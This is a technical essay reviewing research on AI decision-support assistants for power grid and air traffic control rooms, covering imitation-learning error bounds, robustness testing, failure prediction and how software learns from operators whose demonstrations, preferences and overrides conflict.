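The best-known mathematical result on this problem concerns imitation learning, in which software copies an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell published it in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Take a task of *T* steps in which each step can cost at most 1, and let *ε* be the average probability that the software chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets. Then

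*cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε*

The square comes from two factors of *T*. Over the whole task, the software makes on average about *T × ε* mistakes on the expert's usual path. A single mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings offer no guidance. In the worst case, it then gets everything wrong until the end, making up to *T* mistakes.

If the software has an error rate of one in a thousand per step and never recovers from its first error, errors affect an average of 0.055 steps in a ten-step task and 4.9 in a hundred-step task, about 89 times as many. If it recovered from each error immediately, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1, growing only in proportion to the task's length.

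The formula gives an upper limit, and many systems do better. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the amount of data needed for good imitation need not grow with the length of the task. Their result requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the software can represent the expert's behaviour.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The developers let the software act, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the training data include the software's own mistakes and ways to recover from them. The extra loss is then roughly *u × T × ε*, where *u* is the most loss that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can repair a mistake in a few steps, *u* is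 small and the extra loss grows in proportion to *T*. If a mistake is beyond repair, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra loss again grows with the square of *T*.

Applying this to control rooms takes some care. The theorem counts the software's mistakes, but in the example above the operator caused the departure and may have been right. The theorem also concerns imitation, while many grid agents learn by trial and error. In both settings, though, accuracy on the usual path is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. Developers can also apply DAgger's remedy by training an assistant on the states that operator and assistant reach together, including those that follow an override. Someone would then have to judge the right action in each of those states, and operators may disagree.

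### Replanning after every action

An assistant can also discard the rest of its plan after each action and compute a new one from the current state. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model predictive control. In the example, the assistant would plan from a state in which only one substation has switched and a power station has reduced its output. This requires fresh measurements and enough computing time to finish before the decision deadline.

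Replanning gets rid of outdated advice, but the quality of the new advice depends on how the assistant produces it. A program that calculates power flows can evaluate a grid in which only some of the planned switching has been done about as well as any other grid, because the physics is the same. A learned policy may be less reliable, because it replans from the same unfamiliar state that caused the original problem.

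A new plan may also depend on full cooperation just as much as the old one did. Suppose an assistant can choose between two remedies, again with invented figures. The first takes two actions and keeps the grid safe 99% of the time if the operator carries out both, but only 70% of the time if the operator stops after one. The second takes a single action and keeps the grid safe 95% of the time. A planner that expects full cooperation picks the first. If the operator carries out the second action with probability *q*, however, the first remedy is safe with probability

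*0.99 × q + 0.70 × (1 − q)*

At *q* = 0.8 this comes to 93.2%, which is worse than the single action. The two-step remedy is better only when *q* is above about 0.86.

If designers can estimate *q*, they can build it into the planner. Otherwise, they can still restrict the assistant to sequences that are safe to stop at any point, which requires no model of the operator but rules out some good plans.

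Another option is to let operators choose among several plans. GridOptions, the tool for congested lines, does this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in use in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers plans that differ in their actions and in how they balance grid security against complexity. An operator who dislikes one plan can switch to another that the software has already evaluated. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that operators should also be able to enter their own remedy and compare it with the recommended ones. The assistant could then evaluate a departure before it happened. The paper adds that the tool still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

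### Training with varied partners

Developers can also prepare an assistant for departures from its plan by training it with simulated partners who behave differently. Most of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Carroll and colleagues found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that agents trained with copies of themselves scored well together but much worse with people. Each had learned to rely on a partner who moved exactly as it would. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recordings, did better with people.

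In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to work with people without using recordings of people, which are expensive. They first trained a group of agents separately from different random starting points, which gave the agents different habits. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them and with earlier, less skilled versions of each. Training with the earlier versions taught it to cope with a partner who is slow or makes mistakes. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than the alternatives, including one trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred it as a partner.

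Later work questioned whether the variety of partners was what mattered. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Gessler and colleagues trained agents with copies of themselves but added states that an unfamiliar partner might cause. Agents trained separately in this way cooperated well with each other. The researchers concluded that most failures in the original game came from training on too narrow a range of states, which made the game a poor test of cooperation. Jha and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Agents they trained with a single partner in a very large number of different kitchens cooperated better with new partners, including people.

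If the same holds for power grids, developers could make good progress without an accurate model of how operators think, by starting training runs from half-finished plans, delayed actions and substituted remedies. But the evidence so far comes from a cooking game, where a mistake wastes a few seconds. The partners in the game are also equals, while a grid operator can reject everything the assistant proposes.

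Simulated control room operators could be based on behavioural differences that researchers have already measured. One could accept every advisory, another could act ten minutes late, a third could always change generation where the assistant recommends switching, and a fourth could carry out only the first action of any plan. They should also differ in how consistent they are, as the participants in the Swedish air traffic experiment did in the timing of their interventions.

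An assistant trained to work with anyone may avoid plans that depend on cooperation. In the example of the two remedies, it would choose the single action, which is safe 95% of the time, even when its operator would have completed the two-step plan and raised that to 99%.

### Predicting the assistant's own failure

Even a broadly trained assistant will sometimes meet a state it handles badly, so some researchers train a second model to recognise when the first is about to fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* for three agents on a simulated 118-node grid, with an electricity mix meant to represent 2050. The first agent did nothing and served as a baseline. The second switched equipment at substations when a line exceeded 95% of its capacity. The third also searched for better grid layouts once a line exceeded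 85%. Each agent attempted 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. About 40,000 of the 49,860 runs ended in grid failure.

Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid just before each failure. In the largest group, with 39% of the failures, the agent had moved the grid far from its original layout. An average of 5.5 substations differed from that layout, compared with 0.9 in the next largest group, where lines had disconnected. Most failures in the largest group must have come from the two active agents, because 82% of the do-nothing agent's failures fell into two other groups.

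Five minutes before such a failure, the most heavily loaded line was carrying 103% of its capacity on average, compared with 143% in the group with disconnected lines. An operator who judged the danger by line loads alone would have had little warning. The result fits the idea that agents do worse the further the grid is from its usual layout, but does not prove it. Agents also switch more when they are in difficulty, so the changed layout may be a symptom of the difficulty. No operator took part, so the experiment does not show what happens when a person makes some of the changes.

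For the predictor, the researchers collected 189,563 snapshots of the grid. Half came from moments when lines were heavily loaded but the grid survived. The rest came from one, three or five steps (5, 15 or 25 minutes) before a failure. The best of five models sorted 82% of the test snapshots correctly into these four classes. It distinguished survival from upcoming failure in 87% of cases.

In a real control room, failures would be far rarer than in this balanced sample. Suppose that 1% of heavily loaded moments lead to a failure, and that the model correctly classifies 87% of the moments that lead to a failure and 87% of those that don't. In 1,000 heavily loaded moments, it would predict about nine of the ten failures and raise 129 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

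The length of the warning matters as well. On the night of the Italian blackout, operators took ten minutes after the telephone call to cut imports. A warning of 15 or 25 minutes would have left enough time to do this, but 5 minutes would have been too short.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, is building failure prediction into an assistant. Bessa's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS*, list this among the alarm functions of the project's open-source platform for grid operators, alongside uncertainty estimates. The slides give no results. The project planned to integrate the platform's parts at RTE in April 2026. A predictor trained only on agents acting alone may be unreliable after an operator overrides the assistant, so its training data would have to include overrides. Designers would also have to decide separately what should happen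 after an alarm and who should then be in control.

### Tests that disturb the data

Testers find out how an assistant copes with unexpected conditions by deliberately disturbing it and measuring the effect on its performance. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, distinguish robustness, which is how well an agent maintains its performance under a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers afterwards. They measured both for an existing agent on a simulated 14-node grid, averaging over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each.

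Three programs, which they call perturbation agents, falsified the data that the grid agent received and left the simulated grid itself alone:

- The first imitated faulty instruments. At each step it corrupted one measurement with a set probability, either by replacing it with zero or by multiplying it by a random factor. A fault lasted 30 minutes on average.
- The second changed measurements at every step, by at most 10%, to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. According to earlier work that Tjhay and colleagues cite, a control room's standard data checks cannot detect changes of that size.
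- The third learned by trial and error when to attack and how, so as to do the most harm.

The grid agent performed well under the first two programs. With a 20% chance of a new fault at each step, it kept the grid running for about 95% as long as normal. It kept more than 90% of its usual reward and survival time under the second program too. Under the third, both fell below 30% of their usual levels.

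Tjhay and colleagues also counted how often the false data changed the agent's decision. With an 80% chance of a new fault, the random program changed about 27 decisions per 1,000 steps, and the agent still kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time. The learned attacker changed 53, and the agent's performance collapsed. The timing of the changes probably explains the difference. Their size does not, because the random faults led to actions that had even less in common with the agent's original choices. If so, the average rate of operator overrides would be a poor guide to the danger, because a few overrides at a critical moment could matter more than dozens at quieter times.

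The measures of resilience include the reward lost, the time until performance reaches its lowest point and the time it takes to recover. In one episode under the learned attacker, the grid moved sharply away from the state it would otherwise have been in and returned after about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. After a later, smaller displacement, it took 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, to return. A small departure can evidently take longer to repair than a large one, although this comparison rests on two events in a single episode.

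In the use case that Tjhay and colleagues describe, a human dispatcher can accept each recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. Their experiment leaves out the dispatcher, and the simulator carries out whatever the agent chooses. An override disturbs the system at a different point, after the assistant has given its advice. The assistant has correct data and its advice may be good, but the dispatcher applies a different action to the grid.

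A fourth perturbation agent could test this by dropping, delaying or replacing some of the assistant's actions before they reach the grid. Testers could keep most of the existing measures, including survival time, lost reward and time to recover. Random replacements would probably make the assistant look too reliable, for the same reason that random faults did. A program that learned to choose the most harmful overrides would make it look too unreliable, since operators are not trying to cause a blackout. Replacements based on records of what operators did in similar situations would be more realistic than either.

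### Whether test protocols vary the operator

AI4REALNET has the most extensive test protocol for such assistants. The protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report in the European Commission's research database. Perturbation agents for each industry simulate cyberattacks and failures, and questionnaires and user tests cover trust, workload and user experience. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the protocol is meant to assess technical performance, assess robustness and safety, and find "the optimal balance between AI and human". The project will produce its results in two validation campaigns, according to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*.

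None of these descriptions mentions an indicator or scenario that deliberately varies how the operator behaves. They don't list all 62 indicators, so the protocol may contain one. The disturbances they mention affect data and equipment, and the human measures record how people respond to the assistant. Trials with real operators will include some overrides, but unless the testers control the overrides, they cannot tell how the assistant would perform with operators who override twice as often or choose different remedies.

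This would be a notable gap, because the project expects operators to depart from advice. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, an operator can accept, reject or modify the assistant's advice, and the assistant learns from what the operator does. A thorough test would therefore cover the assistant both before and after it has learned from a particular operator.

Tests of AI for air traffic control have a similar limit. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which controllers and AI agents can work on the same traffic at the same time. Testers can vary traffic density, conflict geometry, weather and conditions at the sector boundary, but the controller's behaviour is not one of these parameters.

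*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses AI agents against the list of skills on which human controllers are examined. These skills include resolving conflicts and adjusting an instruction when aircraft would otherwise come too close. The test only partly assesses coordination with other controllers, because that coordination is "fixed and pre-populated". Neighbouring controllers therefore cannot upset the agent's plan during the test by refusing a handover or changing an agreed height.

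Researchers in human reliability analysis have begun to consider the same problem. CREST's *Behavioural Human-AI Reliability in Industrial Control Systems* describes a British fellowship project that will adapt existing methods for predicting operators' errors so that they cover decisions made with AI. The project has no outputs yet.

### What an average can hide

Even a test that includes different kinds of operators can conceal a weakness if it reports only one figure. Suppose that 70% of operators reach a safe outcome with the assistant in 99% of cases, and the other 30% in 90% of cases. The average is

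*0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.963*

The overall result of 96.3% combines 99% reliability in the larger group of operators with 90% in the smaller group. Operators in the smaller group fail ten times as often as the rest and account for 81% of all failures. If one of them is alone on the night shift, the control room is 90% reliable that night.

The average can also rise while the weaker group does worse. If an update lifted the larger group from 99% to 99.9% and lowered the smaller one from 90% to 88.5%, the average would go up to 96.5%, and a developer looking only at that figure would release the update. Separate results for each kind of operator would show the smaller group's decline.

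A small trial may include no one from the weaker group. Five operators chosen at random would all belong to the larger group 17% of the time. Even if someone from the weaker group did take part, an operator who fails in 10% of cases has a 35% chance of completing ten test cases without a failure.

Simulated operators make larger tests practical. The British air traffic simulator runs a single sector at about fifty times real speed, so an eight-hour shift takes roughly ten minutes, and testers could repeat it hundreds of times with each kind of simulated controller. Testers would still need trials with people to check that the simulated controllers behave like real ones and to find habits nobody had thought to include.

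## Learning from operators whose guidance conflicts

An assistant that keeps learning while in use can use three kinds of signal from operators. Demonstrations are records of operators acting on their own, such as the turns an air traffic controller told aircraft to make. Preferences are choices between options, as when a grid operator picks one of several plans in GridOptions. Interventions, which in a control room are overrides, are moments when a person takes over from the software or changes its action.

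Learning software usually treats all three signals as evidence of the best action. When operators disagree, or one operator's choices vary, each signal can mislead the software in a different way.

### The average of two good turns

Two aircraft are converging, and turning one of them by 20 degrees in either direction would keep them apart. In the recordings, half of the controllers turned it right and half turned it left. A common training method adjusts the software until the average squared difference between its output and the recorded actions is as small as possible. If right turns count as positive, a turn of *x* degrees has an average squared error of

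*½ × (x − 20)² + ½ × (x + 20)² = x² + 400*

This is smallest at *x* = 0, so the software learns not to turn the aircraft, and the conflict remains. Every demonstration was correct, and recording more of them would not help. If 70% of the controllers had turned right, the software would learn to turn 8 degrees right, which may also be too little.

A robot experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) produced this failure. The robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and half of its 100 demonstrations went left and half went right. Trained with standard imitation, it pushed the block straight into the obstacle. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) describes a similar choice in air traffic, a simulated head-on conflict that an aircraft can resolve either by climbing and turning left or by descending and accelerating. Averaging the climb and the descent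 would leave the aircraft close to its original altitude.

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, measured the damage from conflicting demonstrations, using data from real people. A simulated robot arm trained on one skilled person's demonstrations put a round nut on a peg in 13% of attempts. Retraining it with ten more demonstrations from the same person raised this to 27%, while adding ten from someone who approached the nut differently lowered it to 7%. In another task, placing a hammer in a drawer, adding five demonstrations from a different person cut success from 25% to 4%. The added demonstrations varied in quality as well as style, so style may not account for all of the damage.

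### How often an operator picks the better option

Preferences avoid averaging actions, because the software learns how good each option is and then picks one. To learn this from people who make mistakes, it needs a model of how they choose. The standard model gives the probability that a person prefers option *a* to option *b* as

*P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Ra − Rb)))*

*Ra* and *Rb* are the true values of the two options, and exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as *β* increases, the person gets closer to always picking the better one.

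If *a* is better by 2, an operator with *β* = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and an operator with *β* = 0.25 chooses it 62% of the time. If each makes half of the choices, they choose *a* 75% of the time overall. A learner that pools the choices and assumes *β* = 1 for everyone estimates from the 75% that the difference is about 1.1, little more than half the true value.

The learner still ranks the options correctly, but the error matters when it has to weigh the difference between them against something else. If *a* also had a drawback of 1.5 on the same scale, which the operators had ignored, *a* would still be worth choosing because the true difference is 2. The assistant would recommend *b* because it estimates the difference at only 1.1.

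More data of the same kind would not correct this. The formula contains only the product of *β* and the difference, so an operator with *β* = 0.5 who faces a difference of 4 chooses like one with *β* = 1 who faces a difference of 2. To distinguish careless choices from choices between options of similar value, developers need some cases where they already know the values. A control room's training simulator could supply such cases.

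Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that researchers often leave *β* at 1 or another fixed value. In their simulations, setting it too high did more harm than setting it too low. Under the formula, a higher *β* makes mistakes less probable, so when a person picks the worse option, the learner more readily concludes that it is better. If the true difference between the options is 2, a learner that assumes *β* = 1 gives that mistake a probability of 12%, compared with 0.25% for one that assumes *β* = 3.

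Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who compared routes through a simple grid and demonstrated routes with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating *β* from each person's data improved what the software learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. An operator's reliability may likewise depend on the type of feedback. Someone who compares two plans well when the control room is quiet may choose poor overrides when alarms are sounding.

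### Errors and missing information

Operators can also disagree because they know something the assistant doesn't. For example, a local rule might forbid switching at a substation while a crew is working there, and the assistant might have no record of the crews. Operators always switch unless a crew is present, in which case they always change generation instead. If a crew is present in 40% of cases, operators will appear in the data to prefer switching 60% of the time.

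Error-prone operators could produce the same 60%. With *β* = 1, that figure would mean switching is better by about 0.4, a difference too small to worry about. But under the local rule, always recommending the switch would be wrong in four cases out of ten.

Showing operators the same case again can help distinguish the two explanations. Random errors vary between repeats, while operators who follow a rule should give the same answer as long as the crew is there. The test is imperfect because operators also switch between equally good solutions, as the Swedish air traffic experiment suggests.

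Demonstrations can have the same problem. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) explains that a person controlling a robot hand may respond consistently to cues that the learning software never receives, which makes the demonstrations look inconsistent in the data. In a control room, the missing cue could be a telephone call from a neighbouring grid. Adding the call to the data would resolve the contradiction, whereas treating the operator as unreliable would discard useful information.

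### What pooled preferences converge to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is absent from the learner's data, including unrecorded facts, differences between people and random errors. The paper proves that a learner using the standard model on pooled preferences ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often.

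In an invented example, operators can relieve an overloaded line by switching, changing generation or cutting consumption. Sixty percent of them prefer the remedies in that order. The other 40% prefer changing generation, then cutting consumption, then switching.

| Remedy | Preferred to switching | Preferred to changing generation | Preferred to cutting consumption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
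| Switching | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Changing generation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cutting consumption | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner would rank changing generation highest, although most operators prefer switching. Changing generation may be a sensible compromise, since no operator ranks it last. But if the designers had left out cutting consumption, which no operator ranks first, the learner would have ranked switching highest. The assistant's advice therefore depends partly on which alternatives the designers include.

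Operators could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences, an incentive that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% falsely ranked changing generation last, its average would fall to 40% and switching would win with 60%. In a control room, operators might reject acceptable advisories to steer the assistant towards the remedy they prefer.

Pooling preferences also loses information about how much is at stake. Suppose switching is better by 1 on 80% of shifts but worse by 10 on the other 20%, for a reason the software cannot detect. Switching is worse by 1.2 on average, but operators who always choose correctly prefer it 80% of the time, so a learner trained on their choices would rank it higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell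 Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need them.

They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Except in some unusual cases, the ranking is correct if the hidden influences affect every option in the same random way. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting this condition, but a rule that forbids one particular action does not.

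Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single number. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in value the visible data explain. They tested it on chatbot responses that people had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. One version gave scores of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. When they mixed the two without saying which was which, the score fell to 0.53. A low score could warn developers that an assistant lacks information, but random errors also lower it, so someone still has to find the cause.

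The estimated ranges can also make the software more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues rated each response by the bottom of its range and tested the ratings on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data rated the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. The best version with cautious ratings did so in 13% of cases, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. In the grid example, the same caution would count against switching, because switching is much worse on some shifts.

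### Fifty people scoring the same games

People can also score software while they watch it, but their standards change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that one person could give very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration early in training and expect results later.

The data came from an earlier project, GUIDE, in which 50 people scored learning agents in three video games: Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Each person scored for five minutes in Bowling and ten in each of the other games. GUIDE trained a model to predict the scores, then used it to keep training the agent after the person left.

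Ji and Chen converted the scores into preferences instead. They compared only clips from the same five-second window, because a person's standards had little time to change within it. If two scores differed by less than 5% of the scale, they recorded no preference. They then trained a separate model for each person. In a second version, called Voting, they had all 50 models vote on every pair of clips and trained a final model on the vote shares.

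They compared both versions with GUIDE and with an agent that received rewards only from the game. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, they also tested an agent with detailed rewards designed by experts. The agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other games.

The individual models beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 people who scored best on a cognitive test, but fell slightly below it in Find Treasure with all 50 people. Voting gave the best results with either group and beat the expert-designed rewards in both games that had them. Training one model on everyone's comparisons did well in Bowling but fell behind Voting in the other two games. Ji and Chen present most of these results as learning curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences.

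Voting worked well here because the people were judging the same game and most of their disagreement was probably noise. In a control room, a few operators may disagree because they know a local rule, and the majority would outvote them. The final model still learns from pooled preferences, so giving each person a separate model first does not remove the problem Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

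### Interventions at the wrong moment

An intervention shows when a person took over and what that person did next, and either can mislead the software. Some methods penalise the software's last step before the takeover. If the person reacts late, these methods miss the actual mistake and penalise a later step that may have been harmless.

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the timing of a person's interventions varies. Two people watched 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks, five times each, and marked when they would step in. More than half of their interventions differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one person's differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

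GAINS, the learning method they developed in response, gives the robot 10 points for completing a task and takes away 1 for the step before an intervention. It estimates the range of total points that could follow each possible action, not just the average. The robot then favours actions whose poorer outcomes are still acceptable. For example, suppose one action leads equally often to 9 points or 1, and another always leads to 4.5. The first has the higher average (5 against 4.5), but the robot would choose the second if it compared only the worse half of each action's outcomes (4.5 against 1).

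Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. On the two hardest, arranging boxes and straightening a rope, it clearly beat four other methods. It succeeded in 94% of the box trials, 44% better than RLIF, which also learns from the moment of intervention but estimates only an average. It beat the other three, HIL-SERL, AWAC and Sirius, by 63% to 75%. On the easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, AWAC did about as well as GAINS. When the researchers disturbed the robot's movements, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average. In two tasks with real robots, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it exceeded 90% success after 35 to 60 minutes of training.

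The simulations are weaker evidence about inconsistent people than these figures suggest. People decided only when to intervene, and trained software supplied the corrections. For the boxes and the rope, the researchers had trained that software with GAINS. They also did not vary how inconsistent the timing of interventions was. When they removed parts of the method, the largest reported drop in success on the boxes, 30.7%, came from undoing an adjustment for rare, large rewards, which has little to do with timing. Choosing actions by their average outcomes or sampling them at random also hurt performance, so the cautious approach did contribute.

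Late interventions cause another problem. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path until a person stops it just before a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Similarly, a grid operator who steps in only after a line is overloaded shows the assistant how to relieve an overload, but not how to prevent one. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking figure, with equal amounts of data, training with short delays earned an average reward of 4,165, compared with 3,343 for long delays.

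They then asked people who supervised a simulated car to rate how late each intervention had been, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. Their method uses these ratings to estimate which earlier actions were risky. On a busy motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with this method, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, a standard method that copies people's corrections. With rougher ratings, that rate rose from 34% to 58%. At a simulated intersection, the improvement was much smaller, from 45% to 40%.

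Operators may intervene because of a problem that began much earlier. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. When people took over, the robot's action was about as good as at other times, but its progress had stalled. A control-room operator who rejects the fourth advisory in a sequence may similarly be reacting to a lack of progress since the first.

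People's corrections in that study were often not the best available, and sometimes followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treated corrections mainly as suggestions for the robot to explore. The robot received a small bonus for actions taken under human control, and the bonus had less influence as interventions became rarer. When four other people supervised simulated robots in 48 runs, this method beat all five alternatives. By contrast, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best correction, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

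The amount of intervention also depends on the supervisor. In *I3L* (2026), three people supervised a robot that was learning to hang up a mug. In the first round, interventions made up 16.1% of the first person's session, 34.6% of the second's and 16.4% of the third's. Software that treated every intervention as a fault would have recorded a fault rate about twice as high under the second supervisor as under the other two.

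### Choosing a remedy

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ji and Chen tested their methods on control-room operators. The evidence for the other learning methods also comes from robots, games, simulated driving and chatbots, where people can give feedback quickly and often. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 2,200 interventions for the motorway task alone. An operator who overrides an assistant twice a shift and works 220 shifts a year would need five years to provide as many.

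The right remedy depends on why the guidance conflicts. When operators use different but equally good solutions, the software can keep the strategies separate. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) sorts recorded actions into groups. The software first chooses a group, such as right turns, and then works out the exact action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes other methods. One is diffusion, which refines random noise step by step, so different starting points can lead to different strategies.

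Software built to separate strategies can still blur them. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that if a program's output changes smoothly with its random starting point, some starting points must produce actions that fall between strategies. In the aircraft example, some outputs would be turns that are too small. Gandhi and colleagues tried a network with a separate component for each of two demonstrators, and it did worse than their ordinary networks in five of eight comparisons. The software also has to keep to one strategy throughout a long plan, and *Behavior Transformers* reports that some competing methods kept switching partway through. Some of the separated strategies can also be bad, because a repeated mistake forms its own group.

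Modelling each operator separately works well when operators differ in reliability. If each pair of options is known to differ by 2, a test that counts operators as reliable when they make at least 16 correct choices out of 20 would misclassify about 8% of operators with *β* = 1 and about 8% of those with *β* = 0.25. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proposes that the software choose whom to ask by weighing each person's reliability against the cost of asking. But learning an operator's preferences takes more data than measuring reliability, and a shortage of data on individuals was a problem for the MAHALO air traffic project. The software may also give too little weight to the one operator who knows a local rule, because that operator's choices will look like errors.

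Asking operators again can reveal why they disagree. Gandhi and colleagues built an interface that showed people how the original demonstrator worked, marked each of their actions green or red according to whether it was compatible with that approach, and pointed out the parts that differed most. They tested it on a robot that slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. With the original demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded 60% of the time. Adding five demonstrations from a new person lowered the success rate to 30% on average, but instead adding five that the same person gave with the interface raised it to 85%. Only four people took part, and all of them used the interface second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a simulated task, 16 people were randomly assigned to work with or without the interface, and the success rate was 15.7% with it and 9.6% without it.

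Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach treats the original demonstrator's style as correct. A control room could instead ask operators why they overrode an advisory, offering answers such as bad advice, an equally good alternative or information the assistant lacked. Zhu and colleagues note that people can answer such questions after all the data has been collected, so the questions need not interrupt an emergency. But operators may misremember their reasons by the end of a shift.

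Developers can also exclude some overrides from training. In situations familiar to the software, Gandhi and colleagues filtered out demonstrated actions that differed strongly from what it would do. They kept unusual actions in unfamiliar situations. In a task with a square nut, filtering raised success with the least compatible person's data from 27% to 37%, close to the original 39%. In the hammer task, the worst result stayed at 4%.

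In a control room, such a filter could discard the most valuable overrides. When the level gauges stuck in the Halden experiment, the instruments showed a familiar situation, and a crew that recognised the fault had to act against the readings. A filter would classify that response as an unexpected action in a well-known situation. Developers could instead hold such overrides back from training until an experienced operator has reviewed them.

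## Matching advice to the operator, the group or the best solution

An assistant that has learned how its operators work can still recommend that they do something different. Suppose two aircraft are converging and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. The controller on duty usually turns one of them far enough to leave 10 miles. Most colleagues leave 8, and a program that keeps detours short would leave 6. The assistant could recommend any of these turns, or show all three with their advantages and drawbacks and let the controller choose.

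### The case for each kind of advice

Personal advice copies the individual, so here it would aim for 10 miles. It suits decisions with little time and several safe answers, because the controller recognises the solution and can check it quickly. In the MUFASA experiment, controllers accepted replays of their own solutions more often than colleagues' solutions. But the software copies bad habits along with good ones, which *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) calls the main disadvantage of fully personal advice. A controller who tends to turn aircraft too late would receive late advice, and might take it as confirmation that the timing is right.

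Group advice follows the control room's usual practice, in this case 8 miles. Developers can pool everyone's data to learn this practice, and shared habits make handovers easier. But the group's average may suit nobody, as when left and right turns are averaged.

Optimised advice is chosen to meet a stated goal, such as short detours, regardless of what operators usually do. It can therefore include solutions that no operator has thought of, but the goal may leave out something that matters. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a search for better network layouts on two European power grids. One grid company required that new layouts not worsen the consequences of losing a busbar, the heavy conductor that joins lines inside a substation. The other company's evaluation currently leaves out busbar failures, so a layout that is best by its standard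 could be unacceptable to the first company.

Offering several options, with evidence for and against each, lets operators add what they know, such as where a repair crew is. Designers also don't have to decide in advance how long a detour is worth taking for an extra mile of separation. But comparing the options takes time and attention, and operators can choose only among those that the software has found or that they think of themselves.

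### What acceptance is worth

Operators who reject advice get no benefit from its quality, so designers may be tempted to judge an assistant by how often operators accept it. A small calculation shows why that can mislead. Let *o* be the probability that the operator's own solution is good, *g* the probability that the advised solution is good, and *a* the share of advice the operator accepts. If the operator accepts good and bad advice equally often, the probability of a good outcome is

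*a × g + (1 − a) × o = o + a × (g − o)*

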